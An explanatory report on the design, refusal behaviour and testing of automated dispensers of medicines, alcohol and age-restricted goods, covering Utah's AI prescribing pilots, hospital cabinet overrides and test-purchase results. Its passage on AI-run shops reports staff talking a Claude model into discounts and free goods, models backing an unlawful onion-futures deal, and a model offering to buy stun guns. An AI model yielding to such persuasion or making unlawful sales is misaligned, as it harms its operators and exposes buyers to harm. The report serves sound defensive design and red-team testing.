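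The state's best reply is that ordinary renewals are not very careful either. In its May memo, the office pointed out that a clinician covering for a colleague often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without asking the prescriber. The office conceded, however, that a pharmacist may know the customer and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, neither of which is possible in a text conversation. It also accepted that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. For example, a pharmacy record can show that a woman collected her antidepressant every month, but not that another doctor has since diagnosed bipolar disorder, which might make the drug unsuitable.

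The objections therefore justify keeping doctors in the process until someone outside the company has measured what the chatbot misses. But they do not show that the chatbot does worse than the hurried refill reviews it would replace, and the pilot's published figures include no comparison of the two.

### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and approved a pilot in which an AI issues initial prescriptions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that Nolla Health's service treats acne, with prices starting at $4.99 a month. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

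The state's description differs in some details. The Utah office requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage, and describes the last stage as a monthly audit of at least 10%. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops across hundreds of cases. The company must report any severe harm to a patient within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. This lets the state tighten control quickly, without waiting for a new agreement.

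The AI may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe oral drugs, including isotretinoin, a much stronger acne treatment. The system blocks patients or refers them to a human if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. The age limit excludes many of the people most likely to have acne and gives them a reason to lie about their age.

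The risk depends more on the drug than on whether the prescription is new or a renewal. A wrong first prescription for acne cream usually causes irritation, whereas wrongly renewing a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. The table compares Nolla and Doctronic with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs under a third agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

| Pilot | Physicians approve in advance | Physicians review afterwards | Agreement with physicians required |
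|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, about 190 drugs for long-term conditions | 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month (original plan) | A benchmark in the original agreement, with no pass mark |
| Legion, psychiatric refills | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then a monthly random sample | Above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla, acne creams and gels | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient, then a sample | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |

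Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail the tests that Legion and Nolla must pass, if the companies count agreement the same way. Its 97% rate, which counts agreement if either of two doctors approved, would pass Nolla's test but not Legion's. The state should therefore set the method of counting as well as the percentage.

### AI-run shops

In 2025, Anthropic worked with the testing company Andon Labs to have one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that staff immediately tried to make the model misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. It was much worse at holding its prices, and staff talked it into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube.

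In a second phase, reported by Anthropic in December 2025, newer models ran the shop more competently. But when an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions months ahead at a fixed price, the models supported it until somebody pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. At about that time, the Wall Street Journal let a Claude model run a vending machine in its newsroom. Joanna Stern's article, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), reports that the model gave away most of its stock and offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray and cigarettes.

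The customers in these offices were adults enjoying themselves, and later models may be harder to fool. The model in Anthropic's office recognised requests that sounded dangerous, but its successors missed a prohibition in an obscure statute. This matters for regulated goods because most unlawful sales of alcohol or medicine sound ordinary. A bottle of wine is lawful for one buyer but not for her younger brother, and a packet of cold tablets is lawful until the buyer reaches the monthly limit. A model's refusal to explain how to make a poison is weak evidence that it would refuse either of those sales.

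### When the buyer sends an agent

The buyer may also be using a language model, such as an AI shopping agent that finds goods, fills in the order and pays with the buyer's card. The seller's duties are the same whoever places the order, so a shop that sells wine to an agent acting for a 16-year-old has sold wine to a 16-year-old.

Agents weaken the checks that online stores have often relied on. A ticked box confirming that the buyer is over 18 is no evidence of age if software ticked it, and a card in an adult's name shows only whose money is being spent. The age an agent gives may be wrong even if it matches the user's account, because a child can use a parent's account. The store should therefore verify any age an agent gives.

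Stronger age checks already require the buyer herself to take part. Under the British rules on digital proof of age, an agent can reserve the bottle, but its user must complete the face or PIN check herself. The American PACT Act, which covers cigarettes and vapes sold by post, requires the seller to check the buyer's age against a database before the sale and have an adult show ID and sign on delivery. The delivery check works even if an agent placed the order, provided the courier does it properly. An online store can do the same for other age-restricted goods by letting the agent fill the basket and holding the order until the user proves her age.

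### Keeping the release outside the conversation

The safest design uses separate software for talking to the customer and for releasing the product. The language model asks questions, explains, and passes on a request. An ordinary program, whose rules the conversation cannot change, decides whether to unlock the drawer or send the prescription. If the request contains only a patient number and the code of an existing prescription, the program can look up the dose itself, and the model cannot enter a larger one even if a patient persuades it to try.

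A rule is only as reliable as the facts it acts on. Nolla's system blocks patients with severe acne at a fixed score, but the AI assesses the severity, so a patient whose acne it underrates gets past the block. Its pregnancy check relies on the patient's answer, which may be false or out of date. By contrast, Doctronic's system can compare a drug and dose with a pharmacy record that the patient did not write. The operator should therefore base each hard stop on a record or measurement wherever one exists.

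Where only the patient knows the answer, the software should store that answer, not the model's interpretation of it. For example, the Utah office has proposed questions for people taking blood thinners. Before each refill, the system would ask about unusual bleeding, signs of a bleed in the brain, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the request to a doctor. A language model could explain what counts as unusual bruising, but the patient should press the yes or no button herself. Otherwise the model might record "a few odd bruises, nothing much" as a no.

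The model can still help stop a sale. Legion's system must hand a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts or signs of mania, which a fixed form could easily miss in a rambling message. Doctronic runs a second AI that monitors the conversations for danger. Letting models stop a sale is fairly safe, because an error delays a patient but does not release a drug. A sensible rule for any dispenser is that the model may add a refusal but never remove one. A robot bartender could call staff when a customer's order makes no sense, while the age check and the pour limit control the valve.

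This separation makes the system less flexible. Under the original agreement, if Doctronic's software cannot match the name on the bottle to the patient, the chatbot apologises and gives a technical support address. A woman who changed her surname when she married last month would be stuck, although any pharmacist could resolve the mismatch by checking her marriage certificate. A fixed rule also repeats its author's mistakes. While flecainide was on the list, nothing in the list itself would have made the software stop a renewal.

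Stricter rules can shut out the patients who most need the service. The Utah office considered allowing a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's medical record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. It estimated that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider, so many would have had no usable record. The office chose instead to have Doctronic encourage both options and record why patients decline. This keeps access open, but when patients decline, the chatbot lacks information that might have stopped a bad renewal.

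Handing unusual cases to a person restores much of the lost flexibility, but it takes up that person's time. At Doctronic's current settings, 28% of requests would still need a doctor even if the state let the AI approve the rest alone. The company has a financial reason to lower that share, which the state has tried to remove through agreements under which companies gain nothing from handing off fewer cases. In practice the company still has to pay for a doctor's time on each case it hands off, so if the share of handoffs falls, the state should check whether better accuracy explains the drop.

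## Refusing the buyer and deciding who may override

A dispenser that refuses a drunk customer only locks a valve or a drawer, whereas a bartender can also explain why, offer him water and call him a cab. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what the screen will display, who will take over, and which staff may override the refusal.

### After the machine decides not to sell

Suppose a man at a hotel's beer cabinet passes the age check, but the camera flags his walk as unsteady. The cabinet must keep its door locked even if his payment has gone through or the network then fails. It should cancel the charge at once, because a man who has paid and received nothing has a fair reason to pull at the door. The screen then shows that the sale has stopped and offers to pass the decision to a member of staff.

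The log should record the time, the rule or reading that stopped the sale, what the screen told the buyer, who took over and what they decided. It should record the camera's reading rather than a conclusion such as "drunk", which anyone who opens the file later may take as an established fact. The law firm Rumberger advises bars to document every incident, partly because a record showing few problems can be invaluable at a trial.

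A customer who is refused another drink may still be in danger from the earlier ones. Denning describes a lawsuit over a couple who, according to the husband's complaint, were celebrating their anniversary at a North Carolina hotel. The restaurant served them 24 drinks in four and a half hours, at least ten of them to the wife. She fell on the way to their room and could not get up, so hotel staff took her upstairs in a wheelchair and left her with her husband. He found her dead of alcohol poisoning the next morning. In 2016 the state's court of appeals allowed his claim to go ahead, over one judge's dissent. If an automated tap had correctly refused to serve her after the tenth drink, she might still have died. When a machine refuses a sale because the customer is intoxicated, it should therefore always call someone to check on them.

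Sending the customer away can also be dangerous. Rumberger cites an Illinois case in which a strip club's employees threw a customer out, asked the valet to bring his car, opened its door and ordered him to leave. The state's supreme court held in 2010 that the club could be liable. A screen that tells a drunk customer to leave also pushes him toward driving, so it should offer him a cab and ask him to wait for staff. At an unstaffed site, a remote attendant needs to be able to send a taxi or an ambulance. If a machine refuses to sell a buyer poison because his messages suggest that he means to harm himself, he needs a person and a crisis line immediately.

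### What to tell the buyer

The screen can give no reason, a neutral reason or the true one.

| Wording | Dignity | Conflict | Gaming the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason: "Sale refused" | Buyer and onlookers are left to guess | Invites repeated attempts and an argument with staff | Gives little away |
| Neutral: "This sale needs a member of staff" | Accuses nobody | Gives the buyer something to do next | Gives little away |
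| True, about a limit: "This band has reached 32 ounces" | Harmless | Little to dispute | Harmless if the limit is public |
| True, about the person: "You appear to be drunk" | Humiliating in front of a queue, and worse if wrong | Likely to provoke | Shows the buyer what to hide |

Research on chatbots suggests that a dispenser should give a reason when it refuses a sale. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reviews a study by Wester and colleagues, in which people often found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that explained or redirected. In another study, by Zheng and colleagues, people disliked unexplained refusals more than replies that gave safe general information and withheld the harmful details. These results are only a rough guide for dispensers, because a customer refused a beer in front of his friends has more to be angry about than someone refused text by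 a chatbot.

The best wording depends on why the machine refuses the sale. For quantity limits and closing times, the machine should give the true reason, which the buyer can check. For age, "Please show ID" tells the buyer both the reason and what to do next. The screen should not display the software's age estimate, because a 17-year-old who sees 24.1 against a threshold of 25 learns that wearing glasses might be enough to pass. For suspected intoxication, neutral wording on the screen is better, and a member of staff can explain quietly after talking to the customer.

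For her safety, a patient needs to know the true reason a kiosk refused her medicine. If it withholds clarithromycin because she takes simvastatin, but the screen shows only "unavailable", she may take the prescription to a pharmacy that has no record of the simvastatin. But a screen in a waiting room shouldn't list her medicines, so the explanation should go to her phone or come from the pharmacist on the video link.

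Operators should not display a false reason for a refusal, such as "out of order", to avoid arguments. A drunk customer would try the next machine, and a patient would wait for a repair that is not coming. A sober customer refused by mistake would not know there was a decision to challenge.

Server training also covers the time before a refusal. According to Denning, North Carolina's regulator suggests that servers first slow service and encourage the customer to eat, then refuse firmly but tactfully. A self-pour system could lengthen the wait between pours late in the evening and show a food menu on the screen. Delay is useful only while the customer may still lawfully buy alcohol.

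### How people respond to a robot that declines

*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a benchmark for robots that disobey unsafe orders. In one scenario, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either lifts it anyway, refuses and says it is worried that someone could get hurt, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly. Participants rate each response from 1 to 7 for qualities such as appropriateness, trust and perceived empathy.

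Offering an alternative is the easiest of these to carry over to a bar. A robot bartender can refuse to pour another whisky and suggest a ginger ale or a taxi. Expressing worry is harder, because a customer may find it insincere from a machine that has only measured how he walks.

People seem to resist robots more than they resist humans. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews an experiment in which participants doing a tedious computer task protested significantly more when a robot was in charge than when a human was. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot and might not accept its authority to punish. The evidence on authority is mixed. In one study people complied more with a robot that had no authority, and in another they followed whoever had authority, human or robot. Making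 the robot look more human helped in an experiment with a robot security guard but made no difference in several others.

A locked valve stops the sale whether or not the customer accepts the robot's authority. The robot's weak authority matters more when the operator wants him to do something next, such as wait for staff or leave his car behind, so a person should make those requests. The refusal can also avoid sounding like a punishment by stating a house rule, such as "The bar checks in with everyone after 32 ounces," instead of "You have been blocked." Another study in the same review found that people complied more when the robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task, so a robot that jokes while it mixes drinks should stop joking when it refuses one.

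### Selling, refusing or asking a person

When a check is inconclusive, the machine can sell, refuse or ask a person. Selling is reasonable if a mistake would do little harm or a reliable check comes later, as when a courier will see the buyer's ID at the door. Refusing is right when a person could add nothing, for example because the buyer has reached a legal monthly limit. Asking is worthwhile when someone can find out what the machine can't. An attendant who only watches the same camera picture can judge little better than the software, but one who can talk to the customer may learn that his slurred speech comes from a stroke last year.

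The person must be reachable whenever the machine is selling. The California Board of Pharmacy tells pharmacies with patient kiosks that they must be able to provide an immediate pharmacist consultation, in person or by telephone, whenever a patient asks, for later supplies as well as the first. A bar needs an equivalent, such as a button at the tap that alerts a named member of staff.

Operators of remote networks can easily employ too few attendants. If 20 cabinets each need help three times an hour and each call lasts two minutes, the calls take 120 minutes of work every hour. That is too much for one attendant, and two would have no pause between calls and would soon be tempted to approve everything. The attendant should also see why the machine stopped the sale, and must be free to refuse it without losing a bonus. Rumberger calls it risky to hold contests that reward staff for selling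 alcohol, and a bonus for clearing held sales would be just as risky.

The handoff also needs a time limit, after which the machine refuses the sale. The screen might show that help should arrive within three minutes, and if nobody answers by then, the machine would cancel the sale and the charge. If it sold instead, a drunk customer would only have to wait, and operators could sell more by cutting staff. With refusal as the default, understaffing costs the operator money. It also leads to refusals for customers whom the software tends to flag by mistake, many of them disabled, so the operator should count unanswered calls and treat a rising number as a fault.

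If a machine refuses to sell a medicine after the time limit, it must direct the buyer to another source, such as a pharmacy that is open and has the drug. In a hospital, even a few minutes' delay can kill, so hospital cabinets let staff take some drugs without waiting for anyone.

### The override at Vanderbilt

A nurse using a typical hospital dispensing cabinet signs in, chooses a patient and sees the drugs a pharmacist has approved for that patient. Selecting one opens its drawer. An override lets an authorised person release goods that the machine has withheld. In a hospital, it lets the nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. Overrides are meant for emergencies, and the hospital decides which drugs are on the override list. Said, Joosub and colleagues point out in *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets* that an override leaves the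 nurse to review a complex order alone.

On 26 December 2017 Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was waiting for a scan. She was recovering from a brain bleed and felt claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. According to the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from CMS, the federal agency that oversees hospitals in the Medicare programme, the order entered the system at 2:47 pm and the pharmacy verified it at 2:49. From then on the drug was available under Murphey's name.

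RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who was also training a colleague, looked for Versed there but did not find it. It was listed under its generic name, midazolam, according to a case summary by the University of Florida (2022). The hospital's medication safety officer testified that the cabinets' technical problems that year had ended weeks earlier. Vaught switched to override and typed "VE". The cabinet searched generic names by default, so Versed did not appear, and she chose the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

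The screen showed a red-box warning that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial's cap carried the words "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Vecuronium is a powder that the nurse has to mix with liquid, whereas Versed is already a liquid. Vaught told inspectors that she read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial and did not recheck the name. She took the drug at 2:59, gave it to Murphey in the radiology department and left. Staff there could see Murphey on a camera, but not clearly enough to tell whether she was breathing. The emergency call went out at 3:29, and Murphey died early the next morning.

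The hospital fired Vaught, and she later lost her nursing licence. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She faced up to eight years in prison, but the judge gave her three years' probation, after which the court would expunge the conviction, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*. Prosecutors argued that using the override showed recklessness. Nurses told KFF Health News that many hospitals routinely use overrides to get drugs quickly.

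The federal inspectors also faulted the hospital, finding that it had failed to protect patients and had not reported the death to the state. The hospital had to file a plan of correction, in which it stated that it was admitting nothing.

Both sides in the argument over the prosecution have a point. Vaught went past several warnings, any one of which should have stopped her. But the cabinet made the mistake possible by opening its override list to her when there was no emergency and the right drug had been ready for ten minutes. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) argued for fixing the system instead of prosecuting the nurse. The prosecution also risked delaying other patients' care. Theresa Collins, a travel nurse, told KFF Health News that she would no longer override a cabinet for anything beyond basic saline, even if patients had to wait. KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted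 in Patient's Death* reports that Vaught now gives speeches about hospital safety and automation.

### What changed in the cabinets

Vanderbilt took vecuronium off its override list in early 2018 but kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, because emergency teams need it immediately to put patients on ventilators. When inspectors visited that autumn, a pharmacist typed "RO", selected rocuronium, and the drawer opened. The hospital's managers told the inspectors that the risk of delay outweighed the case for more safeguards. That is defensible for rocuronium, but it left the two-letter search in place.

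Since 2019, ISMP has recommended that nurses type at least five letters when searching on override. Versed and vecuronium differ at the third letter, so the rule would have kept vecuronium off Vaught's screen. ISMP's 2024 *Call to Action* describes how slowly manufacturers updated their machines to support longer searches. Omnicell has let hospitals set a minimum of up to five letters since 2019, and BD Pyxis has done so since 2022. Hospitals have to turn the setting on themselves. American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets* describes a children's health system that did.

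Five letters are not always enough to tell two drug names apart. ISMP cites a study of real drug-name lists, which found that the closest pair of high-risk drugs in a list most often shared their first six letters. Requiring more letters also creates false refusals, since a nurse who misspells a name or forgets the rule may fail to find an emergency drug. ISMP would prefer a search that narrows with every letter until only one name remains.

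Its other proposal is more useful for dispensers outside hospitals. Before releasing a dangerous drug, the cabinet should require an answer to a relevant question, such as whether the patient is on a ventilator when a nurse removes a paralysing drug. A nurse can dismiss a red warning box without reading it. A question about a ventilator would have made no sense to someone fetching a sedative for an anxious patient, and might have made her look again.

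### Warnings that staff click past

Doctors override most warnings about medicines. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* examined 7,098 drug interaction warnings that a hospital's software raised across 92,272 orders. Doctors overrode 92% of them. Earlier studies found override rates from 58% to 96%.

The main reason is that much of the software warns too often. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so clinicians also miss the warnings that matter. Some warnings go to the wrong person or arrive at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that appears if a doctor opens a patient's medication list before the pharmacist has finished with it.

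A doctor may override a warning without disagreeing with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient", so most were postponing a decision. Others wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, or that the matter belonged to another doctor.

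Override rates can be much lower. In *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, physicians in Saudi Arabia overrode between 22% and 29% of warnings, depending on the type of visit. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. The rate was 60% when the patient had an earlier prescription for such a painkiller on record, and about 4% when there was none. Clinicians presumably reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could do so again. If so, their overrides were sensible, and the software could have checked the prescription history before interrupting them.

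Said and colleagues note that there is no national standard for an acceptable rate of cabinet overrides. A target would be hard to set, because a high rate can mean careless staff or bad warnings. If staff clear nearly every customer the machine flags, the operator should read a sample of the cases before blaming the staff or the warnings.

### Who may override which refusal

For each ground of refusal, the operator should decide in advance who may override it. The buyer may never do so, whatever he types into the machine. Nobody should be able to override a failed age check until a member of staff has examined a document that establishes the buyer's age. A manager may not lift a legal limit on cold tablets. Staff who have spoken to a customer can clear a suspicion of drunkenness, and a pharmacist can release a drug despite a warning.

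An override should release one item to one person. At Vanderbilt the override opened a list of drugs nobody had prescribed for Murphey, which is how a search for a sedative led to a paralysing drug being dispensed. A bar would make the same mistake if a staff card unlocked the whole tap wall until someone locked it again. The machine should also require the employee's own login and a reason that takes a moment's thought, such as "spoke to customer, speech clear, limp is permanent", because staff would soon press a single "approve" button out of habit.

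Emergency access makes sense where delay is more dangerous than releasing the product. A beer tap doesn't need it, because no one needs a beer urgently. A medicine kiosk might need it for an inhaler or an adrenaline pen, but the law would have to allow the release, and a pharmacist should review it straight afterwards.

### What a wrongly refused buyer can do

The simplest remedy for a failed check is another try. A scanner that fails to read a scratched licence should let the buyer scan it again. An age estimate should allow only one retry before the machine asks for a document, because unlimited attempts would let a teenager experiment with hats and lighting. If an intoxication check mistakes a man's limp for drunkenness, a second check a minute later would probably repeat the mistake, so the machine should refer him to a person straight away.

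The person who clears him should also correct the record. If the log still shows a refusal for intoxication, staff on the next shift may treat him as a troublemaker, and a chain that shares its logs could spread the mistake to every branch. The original entry should stay beside the correction, because the operator needs both to find out which customers its software gets wrong. With the customer's consent, the operator could also note on his account that staff should speak to him before any refusal. An apology may also help. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites studies finding that apologising and taking responsibility after a system fails can affect users' trust.

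If the operator does none of this, the buyer may have a legal claim. Rumberger notes warnings that refusing service can lead to discrimination lawsuits, including under the Americans with Disabilities Act, but still advises bars to refuse visibly intoxicated customers, as the law requires. The New South Wales rule that protects sellers who make an honest mistake does not apply if the mistake is discriminatory. A machine that refuses the same disabled man every week is harder to excuse than a barman who misjudged him once, particularly if the man has complained and the operator has changed nothing.

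A buyer who contests a refusal will need evidence, and the operator holds it. Rumberger reports that bars typically keep video for only 30 to 90 days, so the footage may be gone by the time the buyer finds a lawyer. The refusal screen should give him a reference number and a way to complain, and the operator should have to save the recording and the log entry once he does.

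## Testing whether the machine refuses

Customers may complain when a dispenser wrongly refuses them, but a 17-year-old who manages to buy beer won't report it, and the log will show an ordinary purchase. To find out how often the machine makes wrongful sales, the operator has to send people to attempt purchases it should refuse, both before the machine goes into service and regularly afterwards.

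### Cigarette machines in the 1990s

In the early 1990s some American cities required electronic locks on cigarette vending machines, which kept the machine off until an employee unlocked it for a customer. The tobacco industry had proposed these locks as an alternative to banning the machines. *Locking devices on cigarette vending machines* (Forster, Hourigan and Kelder, 1992) evaluated the law in St. Paul, Minnesota. Minors could buy cigarettes at 86% of the sampled locations before the law took effect, 36% three months later and 48% after a year. By then 30% of merchants were still not complying. If that means they had no working lock, some of the sales must have happened at places that had one, presumably because an employee unlocked the machine without checking the customer's age.

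CDC's *Minors' Access to Cigarette Vending Machines* describes a similar law that Arlington, Texas, passed in 1991. In October 1993 an adult tester entered each business first, asked for directions and stayed to watch while a tester aged 15 to 17 used the machine. In Arlington and five neighbouring communities, the minors bought cigarettes at 41 of 42 machines, and no one challenged them. The one failed purchase was at the only machine of Arlington's 16 that had the required lock. One machine is too few to judge how well locks work, but the lack of locks on the other 15 shows that the city had not enforced its law. Arlington then banned cigarette machines from businesses that admit under-18s.

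### Recent tests at cabinets and self-checkouts

Some vending machines that check age themselves still often sell to minors. In 2024, testers aged 16 and 17 tried to buy smokable CBD, a cannabis product that does not intoxicate, from 38 machines in Upper Austria. Most of the machines checked age by reading the buyer's bank card. The testers succeeded at 16 of the 38 machines, or 42%, according to *Testkäufe Jahresbericht 2024*, from the Institut Suchtprävention, which runs the region's test purchases. The institute attributes the poor result mainly to one large supplier. Staffed specialist CBD shops did worse, selling to the testers on 12 of 18 visits.

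Dutch self-checkouts performed even worse. Over one weekend, eight 17-year-olds using whatever tactics they liked bought alcohol on 119 of 134 attempts (van Hoof, 2017, *Underage alcohol-purchasing strategies and alcohol availability through self-checkout lanes in supermarkets*). In California, law students bought alcohol at self-checkouts for UCLA Community Economic Development Clinic's *Self-Checkout*, and a third of them were not asked for ID. In eight cases the checkout did not lock at all, according to Retail Customer Experience.

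Remote checks by a person with a camera have done much better. In *Shop Floor Compliance with Age Restrictions for Tobacco Sales* (van Hoof, Gosselt and de Jong, 2010), 15-year-olds made 100 attempts to buy cigarettes. Sellers complied with the age limit in 96% of attempts with remote checks and 12% with checks in the shop. A later Dutch test, *The effectiveness of ID readers and remote age verification in enhancing compliance* (van Hoof, 2017), covered 132 attempts to buy alcohol. Staff made no mistakes in 87% of purchases with remote checks, 57% in ordinary shops and 34% in shops with ID readers. A mistake was not necessarily a wrongful sale, but the result for ID readers suggests that a device at the till does not always help. A larger Dutch study may help explain why. *Alcohol and Tobacco Sales to Underage Buyers in Dutch Supermarkets* (2016) analysed 800 attempts and found that such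 aids helped cashiers once they had asked for ID, but hardly made them more likely to ask. An automated dispenser can make the request for ID compulsory.

The most favourable results come from Britain, where four retailers tried facial age estimation at self-checkouts and collection lockers in 2022. Customers did not have to show ID if the software judged them to be over a set age, which was between 25 and 30. RASG (2023), the retailers' own group, reports that about 99,800 people used the technology and that the retailers identified no underage sales. However, nobody checked the documents of the customers whom the software let through, so the trials could have missed underage sales. Two retailers also sent 18- and 19-year-olds to test the software, which stopped them for an ID check in all 20 attempts at one retailer and all 30 at the other.

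During the trial, two retailers had to pause for five weeks because of a configuration fault. Sunlight and shop lighting caused failed scans, and the cameras could not detect customers 1.5 metres tall or shorter, or those in wheelchairs. The group wants any such system to have an immediate remote off switch in case someone finds "another anti-spoofing loophole". The word "another" suggests that someone had already found one.

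### A test plan before opening

Testing should begin on the bench. For each hard stop, a technician sets up a condition that should trigger it, then one that falls just short. The ID reader should refuse a licence whose holder turns 21 tomorrow and accept one whose holder turns 21 today. The tap should close at 32 ounces by measuring jug as well as by the screen. The technician also tries a sale a minute after closing time and on the night the clocks change, cuts the power in the middle of a pour, unplugs the network and leaves a handoff unanswered until it times out. Someone should scan every product in the catalogue, because the machine will sell a new cider without an age check if nobody has marked it as alcohol. If a language model talks to buyers, testers should spend a day trying to persuade it to make a sale it should refuse.

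Birthdays need careful testing because people make mistakes with them. Krenmayr and Schmidbauer (2026), in *Testkäufe Jugendschutz in OÖ*, report that 184 of 1,055 ordinary test purchases in Upper Austria in 2025 ended in a sale to a minor, and that in 91 of those the staff had looked at the ID. They attribute these 91 sales to errors in mental arithmetic. Software will not miscalculate an age under pressure, but a programmer who writes "over 21" where the law means "21 or over" will cause the same error at every machine.

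The next step is test purchases, ideally by adults who look underage, so that the operator does not have to use minors. American programmes use people aged 21 to 24, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database. The tester should first try to buy without showing a document, which the machine must refuse, and then show a genuine one, after which it should sell. One visit then checks for both wrongful sales and wrongful refusals. Testers should look close to the legal age. In a 1996 Massachusetts study summarised in *Preventing Smoking in Young People*, youths who looked 16 or 17 had 3.4 times the odds of buying cigarettes compared with those who looked 11 to 15. Tests with real minors need the agreement of the police or the licensing authority.

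The tester should carry on until she has the goods. With human sellers, it seems to matter little where the test stops. In 1994 a 16-year-old in New York State tried to buy cigarettes from 157 retailers, sometimes paying and sometimes claiming to be short of money once the clerk had rung up the sale. He succeeded about as often either way (61% and 68%), according to *May I Buy a Pack of Marlboros, Please?*. With machines and online orders, however, the final handover can fail even if the earlier checks worked. *Alcohol access state identification check failure rates in the age of e-commerce* (2025) found that American sellers failed to check ID properly for about 65% of alcohol ordered online. The failure rate was 27% for third-party delivery drivers and 90% when customers collected their orders in person.

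If the machine uses a camera to detect drunkenness, actors should test it. *Alcohol prevention at sporting events* (Durbeej, Elgán and colleagues, 2016) gives a protocol that suits a dispenser with small changes. It uses the same standard scene as the Stockholm bar tests, everyone involved signs a secrecy agreement, and a pilot comes before the real test. The observer fills in a separate form on the conditions, which for a machine would include lighting, noise and queue length. Each actor should also visit in the same clothes without acting drunk. If the camera flags the actor both times, it is reacting to something other than drunken behaviour. The operator should also pay people with a limp or slurred speech to make purchases, because only they can show how often the software mistakes them for drunks. Testing a breath sensor requires volunteers who have drunk measured doses of alcohol under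 supervision.

In the last test before opening, testers try to cheat the machine. Sisters or lookalike friends swap licences, bank cards and phones, along with the PINs. One tester holds a photograph up to the camera, and another passes a wristband to a friend after staff have activated it. Using another person's ID may be an offence even in a test, so the operator should get the regulator's agreement in writing.

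### How many tests are enough

If a machine refuses all 100 test purchases that it should refuse, its true rate of wrongful sales could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of 100 refusals in a row is 0.97^100, or about 5%. A clean run of 100 tests therefore makes any rate above 3% unlikely, but does not rule out 1% or 2%. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

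The approximation is poor for very small numbers of tests, but an exact calculation works the same way. The two British retailers had no failures in 20 and 30 tests, so their failure rates could still be as high as about 14% and 10%. In Austria, the suppliers were asked to correct their CBD machines, and the machines then passed all five retests, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. A year later, testers were able to buy CBD from one of four machines.

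Comparing a machine with human staff takes more visits. Suppose an operator hopes that its camera will refuse 90% of actors playing drunk, against the 77% that Stockholm's bar staff refused in 2016. With 30 visits to each, the likely result is about 27 refusals against 23, a gap that luck could easily produce. If the true rates are 90% and 77%, a test of that size has only about a one in four chance of finding a difference too large to put down to luck. With about 130 visits to each, the expected result is 117 refusals against 100, and the chance of finding such a difference (the test's statistical power) rises to 80%.

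These calculations assume that each attempt is independent. Age-estimation software will produce much the same estimate for the same face in the same light, so 100 attempts by one 19-year-old are closer to one test than to 100. The operator needs to test many different faces and, for borrowed cards, many different pairs of person and card.

Human sellers vary more from one visit to the next. In the Massachusetts study, young testers were able to buy in a third of their attempts, but 72% of vendors sold to them at least once in six opportunities. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that the staff who answer handoffs will refuse consistently.

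### After opening

For the first hundred or so sales, a member of staff should stand by and decide each case before seeing the machine's decision, much as Utah has doctors approve an AI's first prescriptions. After that, testing has to rely more on the machine's records. Operators tend to log sales less carefully than refusals. For every completed sale, the log should also include the software version, the result of each check and the threshold it used, and whether the camera was working. Without the version number, nobody can tell whether a run of bad sales began with an update.

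Each month, a reviewer who can't see the machine's scores should watch video of a random sample of completed sales before the footage is deleted. If a network makes 10,000 sales a month and the reviewer finds nothing wrong in 300 of them, the true rate of wrongful sales is probably below 1%, which still allows up to 100 a month. Test purchases have to continue because video can show a man swaying or a woman handing beer to a teenager, but not whether a buyer was 20 or 21.

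Operators should publish the following measures. The thresholds are suggestions, and each operator should set its own before opening, when a bad result doesn't yet cost it money.

| Measure | How to calculate it | When to stop unattended sales |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-stop failures | Any release past a fixed rule, in a test or in the log | One |
| Wrongful sales | Sales to testers whom the machine should have refused, per 100 attempts | Five, if the operator accepted a rate of 2% |
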